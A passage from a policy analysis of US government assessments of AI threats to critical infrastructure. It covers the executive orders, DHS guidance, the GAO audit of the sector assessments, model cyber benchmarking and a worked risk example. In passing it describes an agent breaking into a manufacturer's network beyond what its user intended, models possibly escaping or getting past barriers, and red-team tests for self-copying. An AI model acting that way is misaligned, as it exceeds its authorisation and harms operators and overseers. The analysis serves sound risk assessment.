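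Space companies have already lost a similar argument. When the Biden administration renewed the list of sectors in 2024, officials said a separate space sector did not make sense because space was so much a part of many other sectors. ARI replies that space already had regulators, whereas no authority oversees AI on the scale its risks require. This is a fair difference, but it does not answer the officials' objection, which applies at least as well to AI, since ARI itself presents evidence that AI is used across finance, energy and government. The administration also refused to designate the bioeconomy, because officials considered its risks too similar to those of other sectors. ARI has a better answer to that objection, because few other industries have to worry about poisoned training data or the theft of a trained model.

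CISA may also lack the staff to take on another sector. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the administration's 2027 budget plan would cut another 900 positions from the agency (House, 2026, *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*, Newsday). The American Security Project wants more money and staff for CISA along with the new sector.

For now, official policy mostly treats AI data centres as ordinary data centres, with no security requirements of their own, according to New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CISA's category of attacks targeting AI covers systems that support critical infrastructure. An attack on an AI company therefore fits that category much more easily if an infrastructure operator, such as a grid operator, uses the company's models.

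ARI's proposal would remove that uncertainty, but it would also reclassify some threats that had not themselves changed. OpenAI would count as an infrastructure operator, and its AI would count as part of how infrastructure is run. The break-in at Hugging Face would then be an integration threat as well as a capability threat, because OpenAI could have prevented it by not running the agents. The removal test would no longer be useful for AI companies, because removing their AI would leave nothing to protect.

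It would be clearer to ask two questions about an AI company, whatever its legal status. The first is how much others would lose if its service stopped or went wrong, for example after a missile hit a data centre. That depends on how far operators have built the service into their work. The second is what the company's models could do outside it, whether in the hands of thieves or customers or after an escape. The theft of a model matters mainly for this second reason.

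Some dangers from data centres belong to neither kind. ARI warns that large data centres clustered in one region might all disconnect from the grid during a disturbance. If ten centres using 150 megawatts each switched to backup power at once, the grid would have 1,500 megawatts more generation than it needed, and the imbalance could cause further failures. This could happen even if the grid operator used no AI and every model in the data centres worked perfectly. The danger comes from the AI industry's demand for electricity, and engineers would have to plan for it as they would for any group of very large customers.

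### Tools that become systems that act

Garbarino's committee published *National Security Improvements and the Domestic Threat Landscape 25 Years After 9/11/01* on 10 September 2026 (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). In it, the committee warns that AI can help attackers find targets, deceive people and write malicious code, but accepts that it can also help defenders. The committee also recommends closer scrutiny of how extremists use generative AI, according to JNS's *Oct. 7 reshaped US terror threat landscape, new House report says*.

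The committee also expects AI models to need less and less human direction. It argues that as the models improve, the distinction between a tool that assists an operator and a system that carries out much of an operation by itself "will continue to narrow". "Operator" seems to mean whoever is using the AI, such as an attacker, and not a company that runs infrastructure.

If the committee is right, this does not undermine the distinction between capability and integration threats. A criminal might ask a model for code and run it himself, or he might name a waterworks and leave the rest to an agent. Both are capability threats because the AI is outside the waterworks. Similarly, an AI system that forecasts electricity demand is an integration threat whether it shows staff its forecast or schedules the power stations by itself.

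AI agents make it harder to distinguish misuse from accident. Suppose a man tells an agent to get him a pump manufacturer's unpublished manual, and the agent breaks into the manufacturer's network. If he expected a break-in, this is misuse. If he assumed the agent would email the manufacturer to ask for the manual, it is closer to an accident, and if he did not care how the agent got it, the case is somewhere between the two. CISA's category of attacks using AI has the same difficulty, because it is harder to say who is attacking when an agent, rather than a person, chooses the steps.

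When control-room tools act by themselves, more threats depend on both capability and integration. The damage from such a tool's errors then depends much more on what it can do, including whether it can get past the barriers meant to stop it. An assessor who classifies such a tool as an integration threat may check it carefully at installation and then miss a later upgrade that makes it dangerous.

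## Which US assessments cover which kind of threat

US officials have mostly studied the two kinds of threat in separate documents. Intelligence analysts and the agencies that test frontier models consider what more capable AI lets people do, while the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector consider what happens when operators install AI. Both tasks once appeared in neighbouring sections of the same executive order.

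### Two questions in one executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3 required the sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) and other agencies that regulate infrastructure to assess the risks of AI use in their sectors within 90 days and at least once a year after that. They had to consider whether installing AI could expose those sectors to serious breakdowns or make physical attacks and cyberattacks on them easier.

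This nearly matches the definition of an integration threat, because it starts from the AI that operators deploy and includes breakdowns as well as attacks.

Section 4.4 dealt with the capabilities of AI. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how AI might help to counter them. He had to consult AI laboratories and outside experts who test models, then tell the president which types of model might pose these risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee them.

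Section 4.2 of the order also required companies developing the largest models to give the government the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The results of interest included whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Until officials set a more precise threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large.

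The sector assessments went to DHS, the weapons report to the president, and the companies' test results to the Commerce Department. An official comparing the threat of AI-assisted weapons with that of failures in AI forecasting systems would have had to combine work done by different people.

The sector assessments were less one-sided than section 4.3 suggests. CISA's template listed "attacks using AI" as one of its three categories, so the SRMAs also considered attackers whose targets might have no AI. According to GAO, the SRMAs consistently saw AI as a way for adversaries to expand and improve their existing cyber methods. The assessments therefore covered some threats from more capable AI, but only those aimed at infrastructure.

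### What DHS published in 2024

In April 2024 DHS issued its guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, together with its report on AI and weapons. For the guidelines, CISA compared the 17 sector assessments that the SRMAs had submitted in January, looking for AI uses and risks that several sectors shared. DHS then combined the results with existing federal policy.

Biden's order also told DHS to build the guidelines on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For the grid operator, governing would mean deciding who is responsible for the demand forecaster, and mapping would mean writing down which decisions depend on it. Measuring would include testing how large its errors are on very cold evenings. If the errors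 are large, the operator might manage the risk by keeping a second forecast.

DHS also learned from the comparison how operators were using AI. The SRMAs had identified more than 150 beneficial uses, which DHS sorted into ten categories, including forecasting, detecting unusual events, physical security and customer service. Most of the AI that operators had adopted supported work they had already partly automated, and the SRMAs expected more complex uses to come later. Under the removal test, AI that supports partly automated work often adds only a little danger, because the older software it replaced could fail too.

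The weapons report had a different audience, since infrastructure operators can do little about the danger it covered. Section 4.4 pointed to other remedies, such as overseeing the models. It also directed officials to set up a system for suppliers to screen orders of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids for dangerous sequences.

The guidelines were voluntary, but within 240 days of their completion senior White House officials had to coordinate steps towards making all or part of them mandatory, through regulation or other means. That deadline fell in December 2024, a few weeks before a new president took office.

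In November 2024 DHS also published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which came closer than the earlier documents to treating the two kinds of threat together. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It recommends that developers check their models for dangerous capabilities and that operators manage the AI they install. However, CISA officials told GAO that the framework covered the level of impact but not likelihood, so readers could not use it to decide which risks to deal with first.

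President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second round of sector assessments was due at the end of that month. DHS had told GAO in December that its improved template would help the agencies finish them, but GAO's later account of DHS's progress does not mention a second round. The revocation ended the requirement to assess each year how AI was making infrastructure more vulnerable, although the SRMAs are still legally required to assess risks in their sectors and can include AI.

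### What the annual threat assessments add

The government's annual threat assessments focus on how attackers use AI. DHS's assessment of domestic threats, the Homeland Threat Assessment, warned of capability threats in both its 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 edition, published in September 2023, said that attackers had begun testing AI-written malware and AI-assisted programming, and predicted that these would make attacks on targets such as pipelines and railways faster and harder to detect. The 2025 edition predicted that generative AI would gradually improve attackers' ability to write malware, find weaknesses and deceive people.

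The other assessment is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. It covers the most direct and serious threats to the country, mainly over the next year. The top homeland concerns it lists are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI isn't on that list, although ODNI writes in the foreword that it expects AI and quantum computing to significantly affect national security.

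The agencies may still consider AI important, since the list consists mainly of groups, activities and rivalries, any of which might involve AI. But the arrangement makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. Wang (2026) explains in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* that the document has three parts, on the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors". AI has a chapter in the part on technology and cyberattacks have one in the part on vectors, so a reader who wants to know about an AI-assisted attack on a waterworks has to combine the two.

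Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, gave senators a more concrete example when she presented the assessment on 18 March 2026. According to *ODNI Flags Expanding Missile, Cyber Threats to US* (Collins, 2026), she said that attackers had used AI in 2025 for data extortion against government, health care and emergency services organisations and religious institutions. In data extortion, criminals copy confidential files and demand money for not publishing them. Health care and emergency services are both critical infrastructure sectors, so AI-assisted crime had already reached the kind of organisation that the SRMAs look after. However, Gabbard described the targets as international, and stealing a hospital's files is very different from shutting down its power.

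Outside reviewers found the assessment vague about particular campaigns. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* objects that the assessment doesn't explicitly mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two sets of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. US agencies and their partners had warned in February 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were getting into infrastructure networks to attack them in a major crisis. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's overall analysis of cyber threats but said it hedged on specific operations already under way.

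The omission matters because AI does not help every attacker equally. Hackers already inside a utility's network do not need AI to get in. A threat assessment that says AI will speed up cyberattacks, but not which attackers already have access, leaves out much of what an operator would want to know. The classified version may well include more, and ODNI offers policymakers further material in private.

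The assessment also became outdated quickly. It used information available up to 14 March 2026, and a month later AISI reported the first complete attack by a model on one of its simulated networks. The Five Eyes warning followed in June. An annual assessment is better suited to threats that change slowly, such as another country's missile programme, than to AI models, whose abilities can change several times between editions.

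In November 2025, the House of Representatives passed H.R. 1736, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require a narrower assessment. Every year, DHS would assess how terrorist organisations might use generative AI against the United States. Despite the word "risk" in the bill's title, this would mainly be a threat assessment, because it would start with hostile groups and examine what AI adds to their abilities. The House homeland security committee also called for closer scrutiny of extremists' use of AI in its September 2026 report.

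### Executive Order 14409 and the testing of models

The intelligence agencies estimate what attackers will do with AI. The government can also test AI models to learn what they can do. President Trump's main order on the subject, Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, takes this approach. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the order as a response to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people.

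*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The agencies use these tests to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above it and so counts as a "covered frontier model".

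Under the order, a company developing a powerful model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The company and the government can also choose those partners together. They might include a large bank or a power company, which could use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar one.

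These steps are all voluntary for the company, and the order cannot be used to create a licensing system. Biden's reporting rule was compulsory, but it applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Trump's order is based directly on what a model can do, which is a better way to identify capability threats because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

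An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the change to 30 days because companies could fit the review into their other preparations for a release. He also wrote that the framework would apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to each new version of an existing model.

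How officials interpret "step-change" could matter a great deal. Suppose each new version of a model is 15% better at cyberattacks than the last, on whatever scale the NSA uses. After five versions, the model is about twice as good (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). One of the versions will eventually cross a fixed threshold, but the NSA might never see a large enough step if it compares each version only with the one before. The order refers to a threshold, which suggests that the NSA will use a fixed one, but the details are secret.

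The tests also cover only part of what capable AI could do to a country. A model that was exceptionally good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under this order. Biden's rule had covered both areas. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not include every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

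Another part of the order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. It is meant to coordinate how AI companies, infrastructure operators and the government search for software flaws. If six companies scan the software in a common pump controller, for example, they may all find the same flaw and send the manufacturer six reports. The clearinghouse could divide up the scanning, confirm that the flaw is real and help decide which operators need the fix first. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could help operators if the information is timely and specific enough to act on. But it notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers.

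CISA responded quickly to the order's demand for stronger federal defences, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It changes how civilian federal agencies must prioritise software flaws for repair. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls the directive the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies since the order, and says CISA linked it to how quickly AI can find and exploit flaws. The directive does not bind privately owned power companies or town waterworks.

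### More AI for operators, without a matching assessment

Executive Order 14409 mentions infrastructure operators mainly as organizations that need AI. CISA must make it easier for them to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. This makes sense as a response to capability threats, because a small waterworks with no security staff may have no other way to find its weaknesses before an attacker finds them using AI.

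The order also puts more AI into water utilities, and defensive tools can bring weaknesses of their own. Unlike section 4.3 of Biden's order, it does not tell anyone to assess how these tools affect operators' vulnerability. According to Biometric Update, the order also doesn't establish whether such organisations can staff the tools and run them securely.

The administration does set conditions for AI in its own security agencies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, is meant to speed up the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also requires the AI systems those agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The government therefore addressed the risks of integrating AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies in the same week that it omitted those risks for utilities.

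### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it had still not disclosed any of this by 10 September. By then, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, amid allegations that the framework could be used to hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

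There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its tests, companies could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency considered most useful. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives another reason, arguing that the science of testing models is too young for anyone to certify one as safe, and that the framework's real value is giving the government early knowledge of what is coming. A government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

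These reasons apply to the tests and their results, but they are weaker grounds for hiding which companies take part or what sort of model the framework covers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in mid-October which models the framework included, who had access to it, and whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments. The last question affects the public evidence on capability threats, because much of the best evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

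Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the top products of American developers and would exempt cheaper AI software. If that is right, Chinese open-weight models would fall outside it. This gap may be less serious than it sounds, because leading open-weight models have been trailing the best closed ones by some months. Tests of the best American models therefore give early notice of what freely available models may soon be able to do, though they do not show what a particular open-weight model can do at release.

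The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the problems. But companies may not feel very free to refuse. The same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

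A broader assessment that covers both kinds of threat may be coming. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it will consult both AI companies and infrastructure providers and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Readers looking for the report may need to search for "super intelligence", because a few days before the announcement Trump told the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications.

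### How well the sector assessments measured risk

The sector assessments of January 2024 remain the US government's most systematic attempt to examine threats from AI inside critical infrastructure. GAO audited all 17, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector, and published the results in December 2024. It identified six activities from federal guidance on risk and on AI, checked the list with experts at DHS and elsewhere, and then looked for each activity in each assessment.

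| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it, out of 17 | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Linking those remedies to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

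The agencies were good at listing how their sectors used AI, what might go wrong and what people generally do about it. They did badly when they had to compare one risk with another or connect a remedy with the problem it was meant to solve.

To identify potential risks fully, an assessment had to cover threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood. Most of the 17 assessments covered all of these except likelihood, which only one included. That one must also have been incomplete, because GAO found that none of the 17 fully identified potential risks.

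Without an estimate of likelihood, no agency could work out a level of risk, which made it harder to choose remedies. One assessment GAO cites discussed the use of AI to set up and run networks. It mentioned several strategies for keeping the networks reliable but did not identify them. Another described remedies for attacks using AI without specifying which attack each remedy would help against.

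This sort of gap is a problem for anyone with a limited budget. Suppose an assessment of the water sector lists poisoned data, unfamiliar weather and a lost internet connection as risks, and staff training, data checks and backup equipment as remedies, without matching the remedies to the risks. A utility that could afford only one remedy would have to guess which risk it reduced, and would not know whether that risk was the one most likely to cause trouble.

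The SRMAs told GAO 90 days had been too short. Most also said AI was changing quickly and that they had little data on how their sectors used it or what had gone wrong. CISA officials said they had focused on identifying uses of AI and the risks of each use, which helps explain why all 17 assessments did so well on that activity.

The DHS guidance explains the pattern better than these excuses do, though the excuses are fair. Most SRMAs said they had followed the guidance, which contained no instructions to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or link remedies to risks. The assessments lacked the same three things. A shortage of time would probably have left gaps that were more scattered. The shortage of data made precise probabilities impossible, but an agency could still have ranked one risk as more likely than another and given its reasons.

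In its audit, GAO checked whether each element was present but did not judge the quality of the estimates, so an agency could have improved its rating with a made-up probability. An assessment needed only one element of an activity to be rated "partly addressed", so that rating covers a wide range. GAO also left out the names of the agencies and sectors because the information might be sensitive. A power company therefore cannot tell from the audit whether its sector's assessment was the one that considered likelihood or one of the ten that did not connect remedies to risks at all.

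### A recommendation that is still open

CISA had improved its template by the time GAO finished. In the August 2024 version, CISA asked agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, consider risks that cross sectors, and link remedies to particular uses of AI. The template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk.

CISA planned to fill more of the gaps at a November 2024 workshop for the sectors it leads, but did not say whether the other SRMAs would receive the new material. GAO therefore recommended that DHS quickly update its guidance and template and share them with every SRMA. DHS agreed and said it expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

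In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS had moved its estimated completion date to 31 March 2027, two years after the original date. DHS attributed the delay to a pause in carrying out the 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security while the administration reviewed its policy. That review may change which agency is responsible for what, but it is less clear why it should delay instructions for estimating likelihood, which an agency would need under any division of roles. DHS also told GAO that agencies would not automatically start work when the review ended and would then need more time for planning.

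### The main documents compared

The table compares the documents by the question each one answers. In the likelihood column, "in words" means that analysts use terms such as "likely" for some of their judgements and do not calculate a probability.

| Document | Question it answers | Kind of threat covered | Is likelihood given? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector AI risk assessments, January 2024 | What risks does AI bring to each sector? | Mostly integration, with some AI-assisted attacks | In one of 17 | The level of risk, and which remedy suits which risk |
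| DHS guidelines for operators, April 2024 | How should operators manage the risks of AI? | Both, but mostly integration | The order did not require it | Capability threats that bypass infrastructure |
| DHS report on AI and weapons, April 2024 | How might people misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction? | Capability | The order did not require it | AI installed by operators |
| DHS roles framework, November 2024 | Who should do what to make AI in infrastructure safe? | Both | No | A way to rank the risks |
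| DHS Homeland Threat Assessments for 2024 and 2025 | What threatens the country at home in the coming year? | Capability, in their warnings about AI and cyberattacks | In words | How well protected each target is |
| Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | What are the most serious threats to the country, mainly over the next year? | Capability, in its warnings about AI and cyberattacks | In words | Named Chinese campaigns, and models tested after mid-March |
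| Benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 | How good are new models at cyber operations? | Capability | No, it measures ability | Help with biological weapons, and AI installed by operators |

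## Whether the split helps set priorities

An official who can fund only one project might have to choose between protecting old pump controllers from AI-assisted attackers and testing the AI tools that power companies have installed. US assessments offer little basis for comparing these options, because agencies have mostly studied the two kinds of threat separately, and GAO found that none of the 17 sector assessments evaluated the level of risk. Studying the threats separately could still make sense if it produces better estimates and someone then combines them.

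### The case for separate assessments

The argument for assessing the two kinds of threat separately is that they have different causes, different people can act on them, they change at different speeds, and the evidence about them differs.

The two kinds of threat have different causes. An analyst studying AI-written malware has to find out what people can get a model to do and who wants to do it, while one studying a bad demand forecast has to look at the training data, the staff and the decisions that depend on the tool. An assessment of "AI risk" in general could easily recommend staff training for every threat.

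But a town without water has the same problem whatever the cause, so it may be better to prepare for the loss itself. CISA takes this approach in CI Fortify, its advice to operators on running in isolation. Castellanos explains in *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government* that CISA wants utilities to assume that in a conflict attackers will already have some access to their operational technology, and that no outside help will come. A waterworks that can run its pumps by hand is better off after an AI-assisted attack or a failure of its own AI tool.

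This kind of preparation limits damage but does little to prevent it. A plan for disconnecting from the internet would not correct a forecasting system that runs on the grid operator's own computers and underestimates demand. To prevent the shortage, somebody has to know why the forecast is wrong. But the objection seems right for a small waterworks that has made no preparations, because one measure would help with both kinds of threat.

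The second premise is that different groups can act on each threat. AI developers can put safeguards in their models, and intelligence agencies can find out which foreign groups use those models, but neither decides whether a waterworks connects an AI tool to its pumps. Operators and their regulators can decide that, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Separate assessments let each group read about the threats it can act on.

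However, operators can do a great deal about capability threats too. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND paper on how government should respond to AI that helps with cyberattacks, recommends making infrastructure more resilient and bringing AI responsibly into cyber defence. Another RAND paper argues that a lasting strategy depends less on how companies develop models than on how and in what settings people deploy them. An operator who read only about the dangers of her own AI would miss much of what she could usefully do.

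It is still useful to know which dangers an operator cannot affect, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. For threats to her own plant, the premise is a better reason to separate the remedies than to separate the measurements, because she needs to know about both kinds of threat before deciding what to fix first.

The two kinds of threat can also change at different speeds. A new model may improve attackers' abilities within months, while a utility may keep the same controller for decades. On 21 May 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that a month and a half earlier everybody had "started talking about" the growing speed with which attackers find and exploit flaws (Federal News Network, *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts*, 2026).

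However, capability only tends to advance faster than integration. Integration can also speed up, because a supplier can replace the model behind a tool overnight. Attackers also do not always use new abilities as soon as models have them. Many of those who damaged utilities in 2026 needed nothing more sophisticated than an exposed controller.

A weaker form of the premise still holds, because attackers' abilities and operators' weaknesses can change separately. An agency could update its estimate of attackers' abilities after an important model test, and its estimate of operators' weaknesses when many operators buy the same product. It would have to recalculate the combined risk after each update.

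Separating the two kinds of threat lets readers see how much weaker the evidence is for AI inside critical infrastructure. Government testers can run a model against the same simulated network ten times and count how often it succeeds. Nobody can do this with all the AI installed in a country's utilities, so assessors have to rely on surveys, suppliers and whatever companies choose to report.

Separating the two kinds of threat could also make the better-measured one look bigger. A budget official who reads that a model succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, then a paragraph about forecasts that might fail, will probably remember the number. The two also share a gap in the evidence. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the federal government lacks the data and resources to decide where operational technology most needs protection. It also says that policymakers and the Sector Risk Management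 Agencies lack an overall understanding of these systems and of how physical failures could spread.

Without that information, assessors can't turn a test result into a likelihood of harm, and a survey of AI adoption doesn't help. They could collect evidence for each kind of threat separately and still use a shared description of the equipment, its weaknesses and the consequences of losing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) offers a possible structure, because it treats AI as a source of threat within a general model of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

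All four premises give better reasons for separate investigations than for separate totals.

### What separate totals can miss

The figures in this example are invented. A utility faces 10 serious attacks a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $50 million. Its expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $5 million a year.

Suppose more capable AI lets attackers make 30 attacks a year. If the utility changes nothing, its expected loss rises to $15 million. An assessor who studies only attackers would report an increase of $10 million.

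Now suppose the attackers stay as they were, but the utility installs AI that gives them new ways in and doubles their success rate to 2%. The expected loss from attacks becomes $10 million, and AI failures that involve no attacker add $5 million. The total is again $15 million, so an assessor who studies only the utility's AI would also report an increase of $10 million.

Adding both increases to the original $5 million gives $25 million. But if both changes happen, the utility faces 30 attacks with a 2% success rate, which cost it $30 million, and AI failures bring the total to $35 million. Neither assessment counts the $10 million difference, which arises because the 20 extra attacks are each one percentage point more likely to succeed (20 × 0.01 × $50 million).

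| Invented example | Attacks a year | Success rate | Loss from attacks | Loss from AI failure | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1% | $5m | None | $5m |
| More capable attackers | 30 | 1% | $15m | None | $15m |
| Utility installs AI | 10 | 2% | $10m | $5m | $15m |
| Both | 30 | 2% | $30m | $5m | $35m |
| AI defends, few attacks | 10 | 0.5% | $2.5m | $5m | $7.5m |
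| AI defends, many attacks | 30 | 0.5% | $7.5m | $5m | $12.5m |

The assessors could avoid the error by working in order. If the one studying the utility's AI starts with 30 attacks, she finds that installing it raises the loss by $20 million, from $15 million to $35 million. Her colleague reports an increase of $10 million if he assumes the AI has not been installed, and their figures add up to the correct total of $30 million. If he assumes the AI is already in place, he also reports $20 million, and together they count the shared $10 million twice. They need to agree on how many attacks to expect and on who starts from whose result.

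In the last two rows of the table, the AI helps defend the utility and cuts the attackers' success rate to 0.5%. With 30 attacks a year, the total is $12.5 million, less than the $15 million the utility would lose without the AI. With 10 attacks, the total is $7.5 million, more than the original $5 million.

The tool saves $250,000 per attack (0.005 × $50 million), so it takes 20 attacks a year to make up for the $5 million it loses through its own failures. The same tool can therefore be a bad purchase one year and a good one the next, depending on the number of attacks. However well an assessor understands the tool, they cannot say whether the utility should install it without knowing something about the attackers.

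The example assumes that every attack is equally likely to succeed and that every successful attack causes the same loss. It also assumes that installing AI does not change how many attackers target the utility, and that attackers do not affect the AI's other failures. It leaves out the price of the AI and any savings from it.

The missing $10 million arises only if the new attackers can use the new weakness. If the 20 extra attacks all come from beginners who only try factory passwords, their success rate stays at 1% and the total is $25 million, which is what the official would get by adding the separate increases. Assessors therefore need to know how attackers get in as well as how many there are.

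Real figures are much less complete. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* cites a count of 1,162 cyberattacks on American utilities in 2024, 75% more than the year before, but the count doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost. The cost of a successful attack can also be hard to define. CSIS describes how Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group, stayed in the OT network of a small Massachusetts utility for nearly a year. The hackers did not try to cause an immediate blackout. They wanted operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would help in planning a later attack. An assessor could put the cost of that intrusion at almost nothing or at the cost of a future blackout.

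### RAND's ten-year forecast

In 2024 Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy studied AI and critical infrastructure for DHS at a research centre that RAND operates. The standards organisation NISO reports in its summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), that they covered both AI that operators use to monitor and control infrastructure and AI that adversaries use against it. One assessment can therefore cover both kinds of threat, and this one did so in only 22 pages. It still emphasised AI used within infrastructure, since RAND describes the subject as the risks to infrastructure that uses AI, and Gerstein and Leidy drew on research about smart cities, where connected technology helps run urban services.

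Gerstein and Leidy looked ten years ahead, to about 2034. They asked how available AI would be for infrastructure and how five things would change:

- the maturity of the science and technology
- uses, demand and market forces
- resources
- policy, legal, ethical and regulatory obstacles
- how accessible the technology would be.

They also considered which risks AI was likely to bring, and built each scenario from threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. GAO used similar terms when it audited the sector assessments later that year.

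They found that AI would probably spread through most of society, including infrastructure. They expected it to face many of the same issues as other information technology, such as cybersecurity and the protection of data and trade secrets. They also expected its progress to depend on several other fields, including advanced chips, powerful computers and robotics. These findings are sensible, but a utility can't use them to decide what to do first.

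The riskiest assumption was about how capable AI would become. Gerstein and Leidy distinguished narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people across most kinds of thinking, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. They thought that AI would very likely still be only narrow at the end of the ten years.

Nobody can yet say that the prediction was wrong, because the ten years are not over and people disagree about what would count as AGI. But it already looks less certain than "very likely" suggests. "Narrow" is a poor description of frontier models, since one model can draft a letter, write malware and navigate an unfamiliar company network. Anyone who took the word to mean that attackers would need a different tool for each step would have been unprepared for AISI's results in 2026.

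*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes exercises in which participants responded to a crisis involving AGI. The participants' priorities included making infrastructure more resilient, analysing AI and cyber incidents quickly, and having a detailed plan before the crisis began. The exercises show a way to prepare for AGI, but they imagined it without predicting it, so they do not refute the 2024 study, in which another RAND team considered AGI very unlikely before 2034.

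A fixed ten-year horizon is a particular problem for capability threats. AISI first estimated that models' cyber abilities double every eight months, and later put the figure at 4.7 months. Over one year, the growth implied by the two estimates differs by a factor of about two. If either trend continued for ten years, the length of task a model could handle would grow about 33,000 times at the slower rate and about 48 million times at the faster one. Neither figure is a believable forecast, and they differ by a factor of nearly 1,500.

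Long forecasts are still useful, because a waterworks that buys a controller meant to last 20 years has to think about more than next year's attackers. But assessors could state which result would make them reopen the forecast. For example, if they had assumed in a 2024 assessment that no model could complete an industrial attack by itself, they could have promised to revise it as soon as one did so in a test. The revision would have had to start in May 2026, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range. The rest of the assessment might have needed little change.

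### What CISA has said it will prioritise

CISA's ten-page strategy of 26 October 2026, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, largely reaffirms what the agency already does, according to Starks (2026) in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*. "Defend" means leading national cyber defence, "harden" means securing the most important infrastructure, and "prevail" means helping the country withstand attacks and keep communicating.

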